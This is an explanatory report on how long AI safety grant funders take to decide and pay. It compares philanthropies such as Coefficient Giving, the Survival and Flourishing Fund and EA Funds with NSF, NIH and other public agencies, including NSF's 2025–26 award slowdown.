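# How fast AI safety grants are made: philanthropic funders compared with government agencies

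## What does it mean for a grant to be fast?

AI safety research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, and how to keep control of them when they don't. Some of this work happens at the companies that build these systems. Philanthropic funds and government agencies give grants for much of the rest, which is done by universities, small nonprofits and independent researchers. These funders vary widely in how long they take to answer applicants. One averages five days on its smallest grants, while the European Union's research programme allows eight months.

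### Who gives the money

The largest AI safety funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory from a platform where donors pick projects in public, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety grants at $409 million, including its general fund for global catastrophic risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also from Moskovitz.

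The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a much smaller scale, $5–6 million a year until 2024, and backed individuals and new projects that larger funders rarely support. It announced its closure in August 2026, and its parent, EA Funds, opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place. EA Funds is a family of charitable funds in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Two other newcomers are BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making small grants at scale in 2026, and Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several donors allocate money together.

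On the public side, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, jointly run AI Forge, a programme for university research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million pool. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* shows that the pool combines public money with contributions from philanthropies and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so only part of its funding comes from outside the AI companies.

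A grant is money that a funder gives for a stated purpose and does not expect back. The recipient decides how to do the work and usually owes nothing if an honest attempt fails. Under a contract, the funder buys something specified, such as software or test results, and can withhold payment if it doesn't arrive. Many small projects also need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives money for a project without charitable status, keeps the accounts and answers for the spending. Funds can have sponsors too, so a second organisation may have to approve a grant before it is paid.

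### From idea to money

An applicant can wait at several points. The window wait is the time between having a fundable idea and the next date on which a funder accepts applications. Time to decision runs from submitting the application to hearing yes or no. Time to payment runs from submission until the money arrives, so it also includes the grant agreement and due diligence, meaning the legal, financial and reputational checks a funder makes before sending money.

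Horizon Europe, the EU research programme, divides its timetable in much this way. Applicants usually get their results within five months, according to the University of Cambridge's *Preparing and setting up an EC grant*, and successful applicants then have three months to sign the grant agreement. The total time allowed is eight months from the call deadline.

The time between internal approval and payment depends a good deal on who receives the money. At Open Philanthropy in 2023, the median was 52 days for universities and 23 days for individuals. However, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), written by the outgoing manager, lists grants to individuals among the legally complex kinds, many of which took up a disproportionate amount of time.

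The window wait is the easiest part to forget, because no funder's statistics include it. Suppose that ideas arrive evenly through the year and a funder opens one call a year. Somebody whose idea comes just before the deadline waits hardly at all, somebody whose idea comes just after it waits a year, and the average is six months. Add a six-month review and the average time from idea to decision is twelve months, with a range from six to eighteen. A fund that takes applications at any time and answers in one month takes one month. As a formula, the average is

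G/2 + D

where G is the gap between deadlines and D is the time to decision. (Writing the proposal adds the same amount to both cases.)

The two funders in this example differ by eleven months. Slower reviewing accounts for five of those months, and waiting for the annual call accounts for the other six. An agency could get from twelve months down to nine by halving its review time, which probably means finding more reviewers or asking less of them. It could also get there without changing the review, by opening the call twice a year.

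The average window wait is three months only if the two calls are evenly spaced. If they fall two months and then ten months apart, the average is 4.3 months, because five in six ideas arrive during the long gap. Infrequent calls delay rejected applicants even more. Someone who applies at an annual deadline, is rejected after six months and revises the proposal must wait another six months for the next deadline. If the second review also takes six months, the second answer comes eighteen months after the first application.

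In practice, ideas don't arrive evenly. Researchers who know a deadline is coming prepare for it, and some proposals exist only because a call prompted them, so six months probably overstates the wait for people who follow a funder's calendar closely. It is a fairer estimate for unsolicited ideas. The wait also affects some researchers more than others. A professor with a salary and four other projects can postpone a fifth. EA Funds, explaining in August 2026 why its new fund would always be open, pointed to applicants who can't get money in time and settle for a PhD or a secure but possibly less useful job.

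Funds that accept applications all year can still pause grantmaking. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* advertises funds that are "always open to applications", but EA Funds (2025) announced a pause in grantmaking from 1 June to 31 July of that year and told people to apply by 9 May. Someone who had an idea on 10 May could have waited nearly twelve weeks for grantmaking to resume.

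### Figures that do not measure the same thing

Open Philanthropy's median for US nonprofits in 2023 was 25 days, measured from when its staff decided in favour of a grant to when they paid it. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister of the Long-Term Future Fund that supports groups, research and services for the effective altruism movement, reported a median of 27 days from application to response over roughly the same period. The two medians cover almost entirely different stages of the process, so comparing them doesn't show which funder was quicker.

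NSF counts from the receipt of a complete proposal to the notice of a decision. Its average of 6.49 months in fiscal year 2025, reported in its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*, therefore excludes the wait for an application window and the time until payment. Among faster programs, Manifund lists an average of five days for BlueDot's Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 and a 21-day target for the GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German investor launched in September 2026. GTR promises "initial feedback" within those 21 days, and that feedback can be an invitation to a call.

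| Funder | Published figure | Starts at | Ends at | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 6.49 months (mean, fiscal 2025) | Receipt of a complete proposal | Notice of decision | Measured |
| Horizon Europe | 8 months | Deadline of the call | Signed grant agreement | Target |
| Open Philanthropy | 25 days (median, US nonprofits, 2023) | Internal approval | Payment | Measured |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 27 days (median, 2023–24) | Application | Response | Measured |
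| BlueDot Rapid Grants | 5 days (mean, 2026) | Application | Decision | Measured |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 21 days | Application | Decision or invitation to a call | Target |

Some big funders can't appear in such a table. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research, and the Astralis Foundation, which hopes to move about $100 million in 2026, takes no unsolicited requests. Without a submission date, time to decision can't be measured. Averages also leave out researchers with good ideas whom these funders never contact.

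The last column of the table matters as much as the numbers, because funders miss targets. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, was due to decide on two AI safety calls in summer 2026, and by 1 November it had announced no awardees from either. That looks like a missed deadline, and Manifund counts it as one, but Schmidt Sciences may have made decisions it hadn't yet announced. Lightcone Commons had also published no results by 1 November, yet that day one applicant, Manifold Markets, was telling people about its $275,000 grant. Applicants' own accounts can give exact dates, but each describes a single case, and people with a grievance have more reason to write one. EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund without stating a response time, saying it would not give numbers "before we can stand behind them". By November the fund was stating six to eight weeks,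 with a warning that responses were currently slower.

### Twenty-seven days, fifty-seven days

*Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* (Zhang, Parikh, Besceli and colleagues, 2024) reports how long the EA Infrastructure Fund took both to answer applicants and to pay grants between mid-June 2023 and the end of March 2024. The median response took 27 days and the mean 42. For grants the fund had paid, the median turnaround was 57 days and the mean 61. An applicant who relied on the median response time and planned to start work in a month would, if successful, typically have received the money about a month late.

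The 30-day difference between the two medians probably overstates the time spent on paperwork, because the medians describe different groups. Zhang and colleagues counted 266 applications. The fund rejected 93 of them without a full evaluation and approved 49, of which it had paid 41 by the time of writing. A median for all responses would include the 93 quick refusals. Approvals probably take longer to decide than refusals, so some of the 30 days is likely to be extra deliberation.

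The 57-day figure also excludes grants that had not yet been paid. The fund had recommended about $1.70 million and paid about $1.39 million. The largest grant that Zhang and colleagues highlighted, $168,000 to the research organisation Rethink Priorities for a model comparing the cost-effectiveness of different causes, was unpaid pending due diligence. A grant of only $6,050 to free a philosopher from teaching one course, with the University of Miami as legal recipient, was also unpaid.

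A mean wait far above the median usually indicates a long tail, in which a minority of cases take several times as long as the typical one. Half of applicants wait less than the median and half wait more, while the mean is the total of all the waits divided by the number of applicants. If ten hypothetical applicants waited 10, 14, 18, 21, 25, 29, 33, 40, 60 and 170 days, their median wait would be 27 days and their mean 42. The Infrastructure Fund reported the same figures, though many other sets of waits would also produce them. Without the 170-day wait, the mean in this example would drop to 28 days, but the median would only drop to 25.

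In the discussion under *Update EAIF is now more funding constrained*, a staff member of the fund guessed that the median wait was about four weeks and thought a mean "somewhat uninformative" because of occasional substantial delays. The median is the better description of a typical case, but it is less helpful to an applicant with a deadline, who can't know in advance whether their application will be delayed. Suppose an applicant must accept or refuse a job offer on day 50. At the fund with the ten invented applicants, two of the ten would still be waiting that day. A fund that answered everybody on day 45 would have a worse median and a worse mean, but nobody would miss the deadline. This applicant needs to know how long it takes for nine in ten applicants to get an answer, and the table above doesn't give that figure for any funder.

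### Rolling applications and rounds

Many of these differences come from a funder's choice about when to compare applicants. With rolling applications, a funder accepts and decides on proposals at any time of year. In a grant round, the funder sets one deadline, then compares all the proposals and decides on them together.

A rolling fund decides on each proposal as it arrives, so it can't compare a March proposal with those that come in June. It funds proposals that clear a bar, which it sets by guessing how good later proposals will be. Suppose a fund can afford three grants, and six proposals arrive one after another with true merits of 5, 7, 6, 9, 4 and 8. If it sets the bar at 6, it funds the 7, the 6 and the 9, and has no money left for the 8. A fund that reviewed all six in one round would choose the 9, the 8 and the 7. That advantage depends on reviewers being able to tell an 8 from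 a 6, and the applicant with the 7 has to wait until all the proposals are in.

The first round of the Alignment Project was a large comparison of this sort. AISI assessed all of the more than 800 applications it received from 42 countries and shortlisted 101. It helped the shortlisted applicants sharpen their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board reviewed the full proposals, which left 60 grantees. The project launched in July 2025, and applications for the second round were to open in summer 2026.

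Lightcone Commons is trying to combine open applications with comparison in rounds. It accepts applications at any time but holds them for the next round, in which evaluators rank the projects and donors choose whose rankings to follow. Its window wait is therefore zero on paper, and the wait for the round counts toward the time to decision. To shorten that time, the platform gives some invited people a budget for immediate grants, and reimburses the budget from whatever the next round allocates to the same project. It also now plans to hold rounds every month instead of every three months. Monthly rounds would cut the average wait for a cut-off date from about six weeks to about two, but each would compare only about a twelfth of the year's new applicants.

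## How long do US federal research agencies take to make an award?

NSF tries to tell applicants within six months whether it will fund them. It did so for 55% of proposals in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), down from 66% the year before. NSF's standard timetable also allows 90 days before the six-month review for researchers to write their proposals, and 30 days after it for a separate office to check the budget and issue the award. An award that keeps to schedule therefore takes about ten months from the day NSF publishes the call.

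### The path of a proposal

The process often starts with a solicitation, a public call that sets out the subject, the money available, who may apply and when. One example is NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for research on making AI systems safe. Universities and nonprofits had 88 days to write a project description of up to 15 pages. They also had to list everybody involved, including unpaid consultants, because NSF staff use the list when they choose reviewers.

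After the deadline, program officers (the staff scientists who run the funding programmes) check that each proposal is complete. They can return an incomplete one without review. In the AI safety call, they could do so if any of four required sections was missing.

Next, the program officer finds outside experts for the merit review. NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* gives at least three as the typical number, and the AI safety call gives a range of three to ten. The experts send in separate written reviews, meet as a panel, or do both. They judge each proposal's intellectual merit (what it could add to knowledge) and broader impacts (what it could do for society). This step probably takes up most of the six months because the experts have jobs elsewhere, and a panel can't meet until enough of them are free on the same days.

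The reviewers only advise the program officer, who writes the recommendation and can pass over a well-reviewed proposal in favour of one that tries a different approach, takes a bigger risk for a bigger possible advance, or builds up a new research area. The six-month period starts at the deadline, or on the day the proposal arrives if that is later, and ends when the division director, a more senior manager, acts on the recommendation. Applying early therefore does not start it sooner.

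An approved proposal goes to NSF's grants office, where staff may check that the costs are reasonable, that the organisation has enough resources to run the project and that its accounting system can handle federal funds. Only a grants officer can commit NSF's money, so researchers who hire somebody after an encouraging call from the program officer do so at their own risk. Once the grants officer signs, NSF sends the award notice to the university or nonprofit that submitted the proposal. According to the solicitation, proposals from new awardees may take longer. This affects AI safety more than older fields because many of its nonprofits are only a few years old.

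The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, reviews each application twice. A panel of outside scientists scores it, and an advisory council then considers the result before the institute decides whether to fund it. For the standard research grant, called the R01, NIH has long taken new applications on three dates a year, in February, June and October. The panel usually meets four or five months after the deadline, and the council two or three months after that. The earliest start date is seven to ten months after the deadline. Because the deadlines are four months apart, applicants also wait two months on average for the next one. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report from the Association of American Medical Colleges, found that the time from application to award has grown over the past two fiscal years.

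### Six months, measured two ways

NSF publishes its average time to decision and the share of proposals it decides within 182 days (six months). Both measures cover rejections as well as awards.

| Fiscal year | Average months to decision | Decided within 182 days | Target for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.83 | 65% | 75% |
| 2022 | 5.80 | 66% | 75% |
| 2023 | 5.60 | 70% | 70% |
| 2024 | 5.87 | 66% | 70% |
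| 2025 | 6.49 | 55% | None set |

NSF missed its target in 2021 and 2022, lowered it from 75% to 70%, met it in 2023 and missed it again in 2024. For fiscal 2026 it replaced the percentage target with a goal of averaging six months or less. NSF's stated reason is "to improve accountability". Judging by past results, the new goal is easier, since NSF would have met it in every year from 2021 to 2024.

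Still, there is a good argument for replacing the share with an average. The share counts a seven-month wait the same as a twenty-month one, so the old target gave staff no reason to hurry once a proposal was late. An average rises with every extra month, but quick answers to some applicants can hide slow answers to others. If NSF answers six applicants after five months and four after seven, the average is 5.8 months, which meets the new target even though four in ten applicants waited longer than six months. If it answers seven after five months and three after nine, 70% get an answer within six months, which met the old target in 2023 and 2024, but the average is 6.2 months, which misses the new one. Applicants would learn more from both figures than from either alone, but NSF has stopped using the share as a goal.

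Both measures largely leave out proposals that are still waiting. Time to decision can be calculated only after the agency decides, so in a year when a backlog builds up, the average can understate how long applicants are waiting. The delay shows up in the average later, when staff clear the backlog.

### One AI safety programme by its dates

The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, a partnership between NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures (the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz), is an example of how these steps add up. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF towards the programme.

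NSF posted the solicitation on 27 February 2023 and set two deadlines, 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. NSF staff explained the programme in a webinar on 5 April, 51 days before the first deadline. On 31 October 2023, NSF announced that it had chosen 11 projects worth $10.9 million in the first round, slightly more than the nine awards and $10 million it had planned for the year.

NSF may have told the winners before its 31 October announcement, so that is the latest likely date for its decisions. According to university records, Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a project shared with the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, began on 1 December 2023. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* has a start date of 30 August 2024. It almost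 certainly belongs to the second round, which had a January 2024 deadline, because its title has the programme's prefix and it isn't among the 11 first-round projects.

| Event | Date | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | 27 February 2023 | – |
| First deadline | 26 May 2023 | 88 days after the solicitation |
| First awards announced | 31 October 2023 | 158 days after the first deadline |
| Augusta project starts | 1 December 2023 | 189 days after the first deadline |
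| Second deadline | 16 January 2024 | 235 days after the first deadline |
| New Hampshire project starts | 30 August 2024 | 227 days after the second deadline |

NSF met its own target in the first round, taking at most 158 days to reach decisions against a target of 182. Even so, the Augusta project started 277 days after the solicitation appeared, a little over nine months. The 227 days in the second round include the grants office's work and a start date that may have suited the university, so they don't establish that NSF missed its target. If the grants office took its standard 30 days, the decision came about two weeks late.

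Waiting for the next deadline made a larger difference than either of these. A researcher who had an idea the day after the first deadline had to wait 234 days for the second. If that researcher had then won an award on New Hampshire's schedule, the project would have started 461 days, or about 15 months, after the idea. A researcher who had an idea on 17 January 2024, the day after the second deadline, could not apply under this solicitation because it had no third deadline.

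Open Philanthropy's money was awarded at the same pace as the government's. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review and read anonymised reviews, but NSF ran the process and chose the winners. NSF's eligibility rules excluded independent researchers, companies and foreign universities. But the programme reached university groups in robotics, power systems and control, and it used an existing review system. Of the 11 first-round projects, two were mainly about generative AI. One, at Harvard, worked on mathematical guarantees for systems like ChatGPT, and the other, at UCLA and Illinois, worked on enforcing safety constraints on what such systems produce. Most of the rest dealt with vehicles, robots or other physical systems.

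### The slowdown of 2025 and 2026

This programme ran in ordinary years, and NSF has made far fewer awards since. AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, gives 10,937 awards for fiscal 2024, 8,647 for 2025 and 6,218 for 2026, a fall of 43% in two years. NSF's obligations, the money it formally committed, fell from $8.3 billion in 2025 to $6.4 billion in 2026, and the agency ended fiscal 2026 with more than $1 billion unspent. Ross (2026) wrote in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* that the number of awards in fiscal 2025 was the lowest since 1985. The 2026 total is more than a quarter lower than that.

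These counts come from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants and openly opposes the administration's research policies. Its counts deserve more trust than its forecasts because they are based on the government's own records. In June 2026 Noam Ross, one of the group's founders, thought the year looked most like 1973, when NSF made about 1,700 awards. NSF had already made about 3,500 awards by June 2026 and went on to make roughly 2,700 more.

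Grant Witness (2026) searched NSF's award dates back to 1970 for periods of at least five working days without a single award. The longest lasted 38 working days, from 24 September to 18 November 2025, during the government shutdown. The next longest, during the 2018–19 shutdown, lasted 22. NSF also made no awards from 4 to 12 June 2026, without a shutdown or budget crisis to explain the gap. Two other unexplained gaps occurred in January and April 2025, after President Trump returned to office. Before those, the last such mid-year gap was in 1970, when NSF made fewer than 500 awards a year.

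The gaps account for only part of the fall. Thirty-three of the 38 working days fell in fiscal 2026, and the June pause brings that year's total to 40 of about 250 working days. At the 2024 rate, NSF would have made about 1,750 awards in 40 days, but it made 4,719 fewer awards than in 2024. Even if staff never caught up on the awards delayed by the gaps, nearly two-thirds of the shortfall has some other cause.

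The biggest cause seems to be money that NSF's core programmes weren't allowed to use. Wen (2026) reports in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese account of a report in *Nature*, that NSF put $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget into a central account. According to an unnamed NSF employee, most of it was for the Grand Research Challenges, a White House initiative in areas including advanced materials and AI. NSF also used to fund many grants in yearly instalments, but now staff mostly have to commit the full amount at the start. A three-year grant of $300,000 uses $100,000 of this year's budget if paid in instalments and all $300,000 if paid in full, so the same budget starts a third as many such grants. The effect should fade as old instalments stop falling due, but in the first years NSF has to pay for old and new grants at once.

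Wen reports that staff also had to submit all new proposals for award by 3 August, eight weeks before the fiscal year ended. By 19 August there were 5,684 awards, with about 400 more proposals in the grants office. Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, reports 6,200 awards by 17 September, and the total barely changed after that. These dates give a rough check on the 30-day allowance for the grants office. The proposals still there on 19 August had been waiting at least 16 days, and nearly all of those that succeeded were awarded within 45 days of the 3 August deadline.

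It is harder to say how much time staff losses and extra checks added, because NSF's figures on time to decision don't separate them from other causes. The administration cut NSF's workforce, which Wen lists among the reasons for a difficult year, and NSF took an average of 123 days to hire someone in fiscal 2025. In July 2025, NSF updated its research-security rules, with a training requirement and a yearly certification about foreign talent-recruitment programmes. It also tested security risk ratings for proposals, starting with a single quantum programme, and plans to extend them to more areas in 2026 and 2027. The ratings are meant for "critical and emerging" technologies, which include AI, so AI safety proposals could well be affected.

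NSF disputes that it is simply failing to spend its budget. Its spokesperson Mike England told the *New York Times* that it had "carried over funds to invest in agency priorities" that match the administration's. In another statement, NSF said it was concentrating on longer and larger grants. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), a letter from the official acting as NSF's director, described a "portfolio-based" approach with fewer and simpler calls for proposals. Congress gives NSF two years to spend its research money, so NSF didn't lose the unspent billion when the year ended.

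The critics say the delay does harm even if NSF eventually spends the money. Scott Delaney, another co-founder of Grant Witness, told Quinn that the delay means "fewer scientists doing less science". Neal Lane, a physicist who ran NSF under President Clinton, called holding back so much of a year's budget unprecedented. The critics have the stronger case on the numbers. Larger grants would explain fewer awards if the total amount of money had stayed the same, but it fell by 23%. The two-year rule is a better defence, but a researcher whose proposal was ready in August 2026 still has to wait for the next fiscal year, and the rule doesn't guarantee that the money will go to the fields it was held back from.

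The cuts also varied by field. Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, compared awards in early September with the average for 2021 to 2024 and found them down by half in astronomy, more than 40% in materials research, more than 30% in chemistry and mathematics, and about 13% in physics. The social, behavioural and economic sciences fell most, with 84 awards by August, about 11% of their usual number. Most of these were in areas such as AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, while sociology, political science and economics received none. Researchers who study how institutions should govern AI would mostly apply to the fields that received no awards, while technical AI work fits the administration's stated priorities.

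NIH also started fiscal 2026 slowly, but unlike NSF it caught up. By the end of November 2025 it had committed only about 5% of what it had committed by the same point in each of the two previous years. By September it had spent its whole $35.2 billion budget for outside research. The number of grants still fell, from about 64,000 in fiscal 2024 to just under 58,500 in 2025 and about 56,600 in 2026. Like NSF, NIH paid for more of its grants in full at the start. Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, reported experts' view that the disruption is deeper than the steady total suggests. The AAMC counted 54% fewer new and competing grants by the end of March 2026 than at the same point in 2024, but only 2% fewer by the end of the year. Most applicants eventually got an answer, many of them months later than they would have two years earlier.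 AIP's newsletter quotes Ross attributing the difference between the two agencies to the tighter conditions Congress put on NIH's spending.

### Built-in delay and disruption

Much of the wait at these agencies would exist even in an ordinary year. NSF's average time to decision was about 5.8 months from 2021 to 2024 and 6.49 months in 2025, so that year's disruptions added at most about three weeks. Some of the usual wait comes from the competition rules, which require NSF to publish the call, give everyone time to write, find reviewers without conflicts of interest and have two separate offices approve the result. An agency spending taxpayers' money mostly can't skip these steps, as a private fund can.

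The yearly budget adds a smaller delay. US law bars agencies from committing money that Congress hasn't provided, so NSF stops making awards each autumn, when one fiscal year ends and the next begins. In the Grant Witness record, the typical autumn gap was 10 working days between 2014 and 2024, and the 2025 gap was 28 days longer.

Shutdowns are harder to classify. No one plans them, but they happen because agencies need new money from Congress every year. Four since 1995 have stopped NSF's awards for at least 12 working days. Some of the recent trouble also predates the current administration. In October and November 2024, NSF made no awards during two periods totalling 15 working days, because Congress had passed a stopgap budget that didn't allow new projects. Those gaps fall in fiscal 2025, so they may account for part of the three weeks.

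Neither the law nor the review process required the withheld billion, the June pause or the early cut-off. These delays are also harder for applicants to plan around than the delays built into the process, which are long but predictable. A professor facing a ten-month process can apply before the current grant runs out. In August 2026, however, a program officer could recommend a proposal that reviewers liked and still have no way to fund it until October at the earliest.

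## How quickly does Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, decide?

In its 2025 call for technical AI safety research, Open Philanthropy aimed to answer first applications within two weeks and decide on full proposals within about two months. Together, these targets come to about two and a half months of the funder's own time, less than half of NSF's six months. Most of what the funder has published about its decision times is targets rather than actual times. The most precise decision time it has given since is twelve days, in an unusual case.

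### From 300 words to a payment

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) covered 21 research areas, from finding inputs that make a model misbehave to detecting harmful behaviour from a model's internal activity. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough.

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which staff used to decide whom to invite to send a full proposal. Staff encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant, because they also wanted to gauge demand for AI safety money. Open Philanthropy recommended that invited applicants send their full proposal, covering their research plan, organisation, timeline and budget, within six weeks. It aimed to decide about two months after receiving the proposal, and paid only after legal due diligence.

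The short first stage prevents a lot of wasted work. An NSF applicant may write 15 pages before learning whether anyone at the agency is interested, while these applicants could find out in two weeks by writing 300 words. But it slows down the eventual winners, who wait two weeks for permission to write the document that decides the outcome.

The targets cover only the time to a decision. To estimate when the money would arrive, the table adds the median times from approval to payment that Open Philanthropy reported for 2023.

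| Stage | US nonprofit | University | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the expression of interest | 14 days | 14 days | Target |
| Writing the full proposal | 42 days | 42 days | Longest time recommended |
| Decision on the full proposal | 61 days | 61 days | Target |
| Legal checks and payment | 25 days | 52 days | Median for 2023 |
| Total | 142 days | 169 days | Estimate |

A university researcher who took all six weeks to write the full proposal would have the money about five and a half months after sending the first 300 words. Writing the proposal in one week would save five weeks. The five-and-a-half-month estimate is probably too low, because funders often miss their targets. NSF's standard timetable takes about ten months from publishing a call to issuing an award.

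Early applicants could also expect quicker answers and a lower bar. Open Philanthropy reviewed applications as they came in and closed the call on 15 April 2025, but kept the form open until 15 July for people it had told to revise and resubmit. It also considered latecomers during that period, with a higher bar, and warned that replies would be slower because most of its staff had moved on to other stages of the project. It was willing to read full proposals in August and September, but said that its bar would rise as staff turned to other work.

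### Why size changes the timing

Grants under the call typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. For small grants, Open Philanthropy expected the written proposal and a short video call to be enough in most cases. For larger ones, staff wanted to discuss their main concerns further. Proposals to start a new organisation needed more due diligence and faced a higher bar than any other kind.

Staff can reasonably accept more doubt about a $50,000 grant than a $5 million one, because a mistake would lose a hundredth as much money. Larger requests also give staff more to check. For example, a new organisation has to hire people, find a legal home and choose leaders who can manage a budget, and any of these can go wrong even when the research idea is good.

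Open Philanthropy also expected to speed up some requests that covered only research expenses, such as access to companies' models, cloud computing and payments to people who produce data. It used a shorter form for these, which left out salaries and travel. They are probably the easiest grants to judge, since the researcher usually already has a job and the budget items have known prices. A month's delay also matters most to applicants like a team that has run out of computing money halfway through an experiment.

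Universities waited about twice as long as US nonprofits for payment in 2023, and overhead arrangements may be one reason. Open Philanthropy limited overhead, the share of a grant that an institution keeps for its general costs, to 10% of direct costs, far below what most large US universities charge federal agencies. If a university waived overhead on gifts, Open Philanthropy was willing to send the money through the university's gift office instead.

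A separate programme funds training, events, groups and media that bring people into AI safety work. Its target for decisions is slower and less precise. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* says most decisions will be made within three months if applicants answer follow-up questions promptly. They can ask for a faster decision but may not get one.

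Before the name change, a member of the team that runs this programme explained in a public discussion how the three-month target worked in practice. The application form told people asking for more than $500,000 to expect the full three months or longer. The project under discussion needed far less, and the staff member guessed that a decision would have taken "significantly less than 3 months", but also wished the team were faster in general. Someone from Manifund, where the project had raised money, said they had read "3 months or less" as "about 3 months" because of their experience with how organisations treat published deadlines. If others read it the same way, a cautious target will drive away applicants for small grants whom the team could have answered in a few weeks.

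### Targets and actual times

The 2025 call's web page still gives only the targets, with no data on the number of applications or awards or on actual waiting times. The two-week and two-month figures are weak evidence of how long applicants waited after April, when the same staff were warning of delays.

Even a perfect record on this call would cover only a small part of the funder's giving. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The $40 million planned for the call is about a ninth of that.

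The same post, from September 2026, reports that Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, 12 days after the first conversation. The grant was to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The case shows that large grants can be approved quickly when staff already have high confidence in the person. It is weak evidence of how long ordinary applicants wait, because the funder chose it to show how fast it can be and few applicants are as accomplished. The 12 days also exclude legal checks and payment, which come after approval.

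Coefficient Giving's description of its procedures is better evidence of a general change. Staff shortened investigations and cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the bar. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. These changes should shorten the wait for everyone with a proposal under review, but it is hard to tell by how much because Coefficient Giving hasn't published a median to compare with its older figures.

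### Too few grantmakers

In 2026 Coefficient Giving had more money than its staff could give away as carefully as they wanted. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, described the problem that May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post meant to attract job applicants. He expected the funder to direct about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year, and dozens of other donors were also asking it for advice. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

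A funder that has plenty of money but is short of staff will naturally prefer bigger grants, which puts small applicants at a disadvantage. Grants in the capacity-building programme average around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*. Giving away $30 million a year takes 100 grants of that size, or about two a week, but only six grants of $5 million. Of all the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for reducing global catastrophic risks, most were made in 2026.

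Muehlhauser divided his team's work into answering proposals, renewing past grants and creating new organisations. To create one, staff identify a gap, find a founder and help the project start. This takes much more staff time per dollar than the other two kinds of work. He still wanted to do more of it because nobody had sent good applications to fill some of the gaps, so his team closed a call for proposals to free up time.

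That was almost certainly the AI governance call. Coefficient Giving originally said it would keep its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance open indefinitely if staffing allowed, but closed it on 25 January 2026, giving the same reason as Muehlhauser and no date for a successor. Its targets had been fairly quick. Staff aimed to answer all expressions of interest within three weeks and most within one, then to say within three more weeks whether they would investigate a full proposal. The investigation had no stated length. People who needed less than $200,000 a year were supposed to try other funders first, so a small project could wait through another funder's entire review before applying here.

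Closing the call did not change how quickly applications are reviewed. But new applicants now have no date for the next call, so nobody can calculate the average wait from idea to decision.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that the shortage had to hold up so much money. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Their work includes testing AI models, training researchers and supporting journalism about AI. He compared Coefficient Giving with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits temporary evaluators for its grant rounds, sometimes including him. By his account, they look into the applicants for a month or two and then move millions of dollars, often to groups like these five. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it is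 too hard to do well in that time, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It might be looking for money elsewhere to avoid depending on one funder. It might have worthwhile uses for more money that fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. Coefficient Giving's staff might have funded it recently and lack time to check every few months whether it could use more. Or it might be waiting for renewal, with nobody free to investigate it. He also said he knew things about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent grantees that made him more doubtful of them, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices.

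The last two reasons for a gap largely support Alexander. A temporary panel could help an organisation that is waiting because nobody has time to look at it, particularly if the panel's job is to check an established group's plans and approve another year. Another reader made an easier suggestion, that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of these reasons applied to which organisation. The point about private information is harder to assess because outsiders can't check it.

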